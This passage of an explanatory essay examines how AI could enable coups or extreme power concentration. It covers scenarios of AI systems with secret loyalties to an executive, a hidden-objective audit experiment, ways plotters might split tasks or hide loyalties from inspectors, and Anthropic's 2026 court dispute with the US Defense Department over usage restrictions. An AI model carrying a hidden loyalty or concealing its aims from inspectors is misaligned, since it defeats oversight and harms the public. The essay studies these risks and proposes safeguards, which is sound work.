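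The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has explored both possibilities in fiction. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), government officials and executives of an invented company, OpenBrain, share an oversight committee. In the ending where people keep control of AI, that committee is left in charge of a superintelligent system. In a later story, *How an AI Company CEO Could Quietly Take Over the World*, a chief executive makes his company's systems secretly loyal to himself. Neither story is evidence that these things will happen. But as the work of Persson, Roland and Tabellini suggests, officials and executives on such a committee would restrain each other only while their interests conflict.

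### Slower routes without a plot

In an article for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also describes how power could become extremely concentrated without a conspiracy. If AI does most of the work, income may shift from workers to the owners of AI, who can spend it on influence. The public may also become less able to understand events, because AI speeds them up or because people rely on a few companies' systems for information.

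Forethought adds that governments with large oil revenues often become less accountable, because they depend less on taxing citizens. A government that got half its revenue from three AI companies might similarly care more about those companies than about its voters.

These routes are harder to police than a coup because an informer may have no secret to reveal and a prosecutor may have no quid pro quo to prove. They are also slower, which gives voters time to respond. A legislature could tax the new fortunes, and citizens could use AI to understand a budget or court ruling that they once needed a lawyer to explain, but no one knows whether they will do so in time.

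### Would anyone stop it?

Nearly everyone would lose from a coup, including most generals, officials and billionaires, so they have good reason to resist. Until AI can do all the work, plotters also need human helpers, who should realise that machines may later replace them too. But people can only resist a coup they recognise, and an executive who asks for a model with fewer restrictions might be planning one or might just want to finish a project sooner. Once his intentions are clear, a strike may do little damage to a government whose machines can do the strikers' jobs. Some people would also welcome a stronger leader, as many Hungarians did at four consecutive elections.

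Rival companies might keep each other in check if their systems were about equally capable. Forethought expects fewer companies to remain at the frontier as costs rise, and even a short lead could matter. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the company will have made progress that would previously have taken 30 months. If AI speeds up research only modestly, the rivals stay close and are much more likely to keep each other in check. A president could also end the rivalry by merging the companies into a national project. A congressional commission has already proposed such a project, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

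A president might also use the warning as an excuse to take over the AI companies, claiming that a chief executive could seize power. A chief executive might hide his best system from the president by making the same claim about him. Georgia's draft law against oligarchs carried a similar danger. Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, but it also wants governments to oversee the companies more closely, which would give officials more power that they could abuse. A safeguard deserves more trust if it requires the person proposing it to be inspected by someone else.

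### AI trained to refuse

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 describing how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. The company asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It compares Claude to the soldiers, officials and citizens whose cooperation past rulers needed. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly.

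OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

The biggest doubt is that whoever trains the system can retrain it. Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining, because people would need to correct its values if they turned out wrong, but this also means a company could train the refusal out. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-use models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. If a government and a company both wanted a system without these rules, they could build one, though they would still need employees to do the work until AI could do it.

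Plotters could also divide their plan into innocent-looking tasks. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup resemble lobbying, and that people look for flaws in a computer system both to repair it and to attack it. Forethought suggests that companies keep records and look for patterns across many conversations. This might catch an official, but an executive who controls the records could delete them.

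### AI that obeys the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), worry about "AI henchmen" that would break any law their owner asked them to. An AI system lacks the fear of prison that may make a human henchman hesitate. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders, especially agents that exercise government power.

It is easier to train and test an AI system to follow the law than to support only legitimate uses of power, because courts have centuries of experience interpreting laws, while people disagree deeply about which uses of power are legitimate. But obedience to the law offers little protection against a leader who can rewrite it. Law-following AI would probably have carried out most of what Fidesz did in Hungary. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each accuse the other of breaking the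 law, and an AI system may not know enough about the facts to tell who is right.

If independent testing of the state's AI agents were only a company policy, a president and the company could drop it together. A statute barring the state from using agents that had not passed an independent test would be harder to get round, because they would have to repeal it or break it. An official who refused to switch on an untested system could also cite the statute in his defence.

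### Several suppliers, shared access and joint approval

Forethought recommends that states buy military AI from several independent developers. If each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. But the chance that at least one does is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. Using three suppliers is therefore safer only if controlling a third of the systems is not enough for a coup, or if the systems without a secret loyalty can stop the others. The suppliers may also be less independent than they look, because they could all have used the same company's AI to design their products.

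A president could give his partner a sole-supplier contract, but he could not do it quietly, because the companies that lost the business would have lawyers, money and a good reason to complain.

Sharing access to AI would reduce the advantage a small group could gain by keeping it to itself. Forethought proposes making most planning tools widely available and giving dangerous hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. It would not share military capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them. The main objection is that wider access also helps terrorists and foreign spies. Equal access may also be of little use if a president can run a million copies and the opposition can afford only a thousand. If a company and a government both opposed sharing, they could withhold the next model. They could not recall copies that other people already had,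 but those copies would gradually become outdated.

Joint authorisation would require several people to approve an order before a large group of military machines acted on it. Suppose an order needs approval from three of five officials, and each has a 10% chance of approving an illegal one. If they decide independently, an illegal order goes through less than 1% of the time. If the president chose all five for their loyalty, it might go through every time.

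Requiring approval from both the government and the company offers no protection if the two are colluding, so a judge or an opposition legislator would need a veto as well. Generals could fairly object that there is no time to collect signatures when a missile is approaching. The law could exempt defence against incoming weapons and keep the requirement for any use of force at home. Forethought also considers a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would leave any such use of force to human troops, who can refuse.

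### Searching for secret loyalties

Inspectors can look for hidden aims by testing a system, examining its internal workings and reading the data and code used to build it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could converse with the model but not examine its internals or training data, did not. This suggests that inspection can work, but inspectors need much more access than companies usually give outsiders.

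It is less clear whether inspectors could find a loyalty that a highly capable AI had helped to hide. The company with the best AI might also have the best tools for concealment, and an inspector who borrowed its tools could not be sure that they had no hidden loyalty themselves. Detection may improve too, and Forethought does not assume that those hiding loyalties will succeed.

Companies can also make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Forethought suggests dividing a model's development between teams, having several people review all the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that others can detect later changes. These rules would force an executive to find more accomplices, which would make the secret harder to keep. The rules must also bind the most senior executives, because they are the most able to demand an exception.

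A government and a company that both wanted to avoid inspection could lock the inspectors out. That would at least warn the public, but they could avoid the warning by replacing the inspectors with friendly ones instead. An inspector whom neither partner can appoint or dismiss is therefore as important here as in the audits described in the previous section.

### Anthropic refuses the Defense Department

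A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a company can resist a government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

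Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would leave a large gap in protection against such surveillance, and so would training AI only to follow the law.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military technology, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

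Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company feared that the penalties would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the risks of being associated with it. In the first section's formula, the government had made the reward for staying honest negative.

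### The government's case

The government's main argument was that elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, should decide how the military fights. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to their limits, which no army would want to do in the middle of a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the think tank America First Policy Institute similarly argued that operations become uncertain when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

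The department also said it could not trust technology it could not inspect. Two of the three appeal judges who heard the case in May took this seriously. One, Neomi Rao, called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the other, Gregory Katsas, said the current version's safety hardly mattered because AI would be totally different in three months.

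The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product was weak. The company could not see how the department used Claude, and could not change or switch off a model once the department had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael also emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Officials who feared sabotage are unlikely to have been finishing a contract with the company.

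### Two courts reach different answers

Hegseth had issued designations under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal trial court in California | Blocks the penalties while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refuses to suspend the designation under the other law |
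| 27 August | California court | Rules the penalties unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. court | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded its authority under the law on supply chain risks. The department remained free to choose another supplier. Before her final ruling, government lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's announcement. They told the court that the military's contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

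The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But it held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

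The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the government may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

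### How rivals responded

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safety provisions "safety theater", though he had a commercial reason to belittle a competitor. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Several technology trade associations, whose members had reason to fear similar treatment, also filed in support of Anthropic.

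Anthropic's refusal was much less effective because the department could turn to other suppliers. Suppose there are four capable companies and each has an 80% chance of refusing a request, independently of the others. All four would refuse only 41% of the time, so the government would find a willing supplier 59% of the time. Having several suppliers protects the public against a secret loyalty in one company's systems, but it also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses. A law that imposed the same limits on all of them would remove this problem.

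Anthropic kept its two restrictions. It could go to court, and it had a product the government wanted. In April, while the lawsuits continued, it held talks with White House officials about Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. A smaller company with a less useful product might have given in.

The dispute is an imperfect test of the safeguards against a coup. The department asked only for lawful uses, and nothing in the court record suggests it was planning to seize power. But the appeals court's reasoning may matter for AI trained to refuse. The majority said the department had "ample support" for its decision, and noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company opposes. On that reasoning, a future administration might exclude a model because it refuses orders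 the administration considers legal. Companies that want military contracts would then have a reason to sell more obedient models.

Forethought had expected contract terms to be hard to remove because a government cannot change them alone. This was partly correct, since the department could punish Anthropic but could not make it sign. But the limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The dispute went to court because the company refused. If it had agreed, the two sides could have removed both restrictions without going to court, and the public might never have found out.
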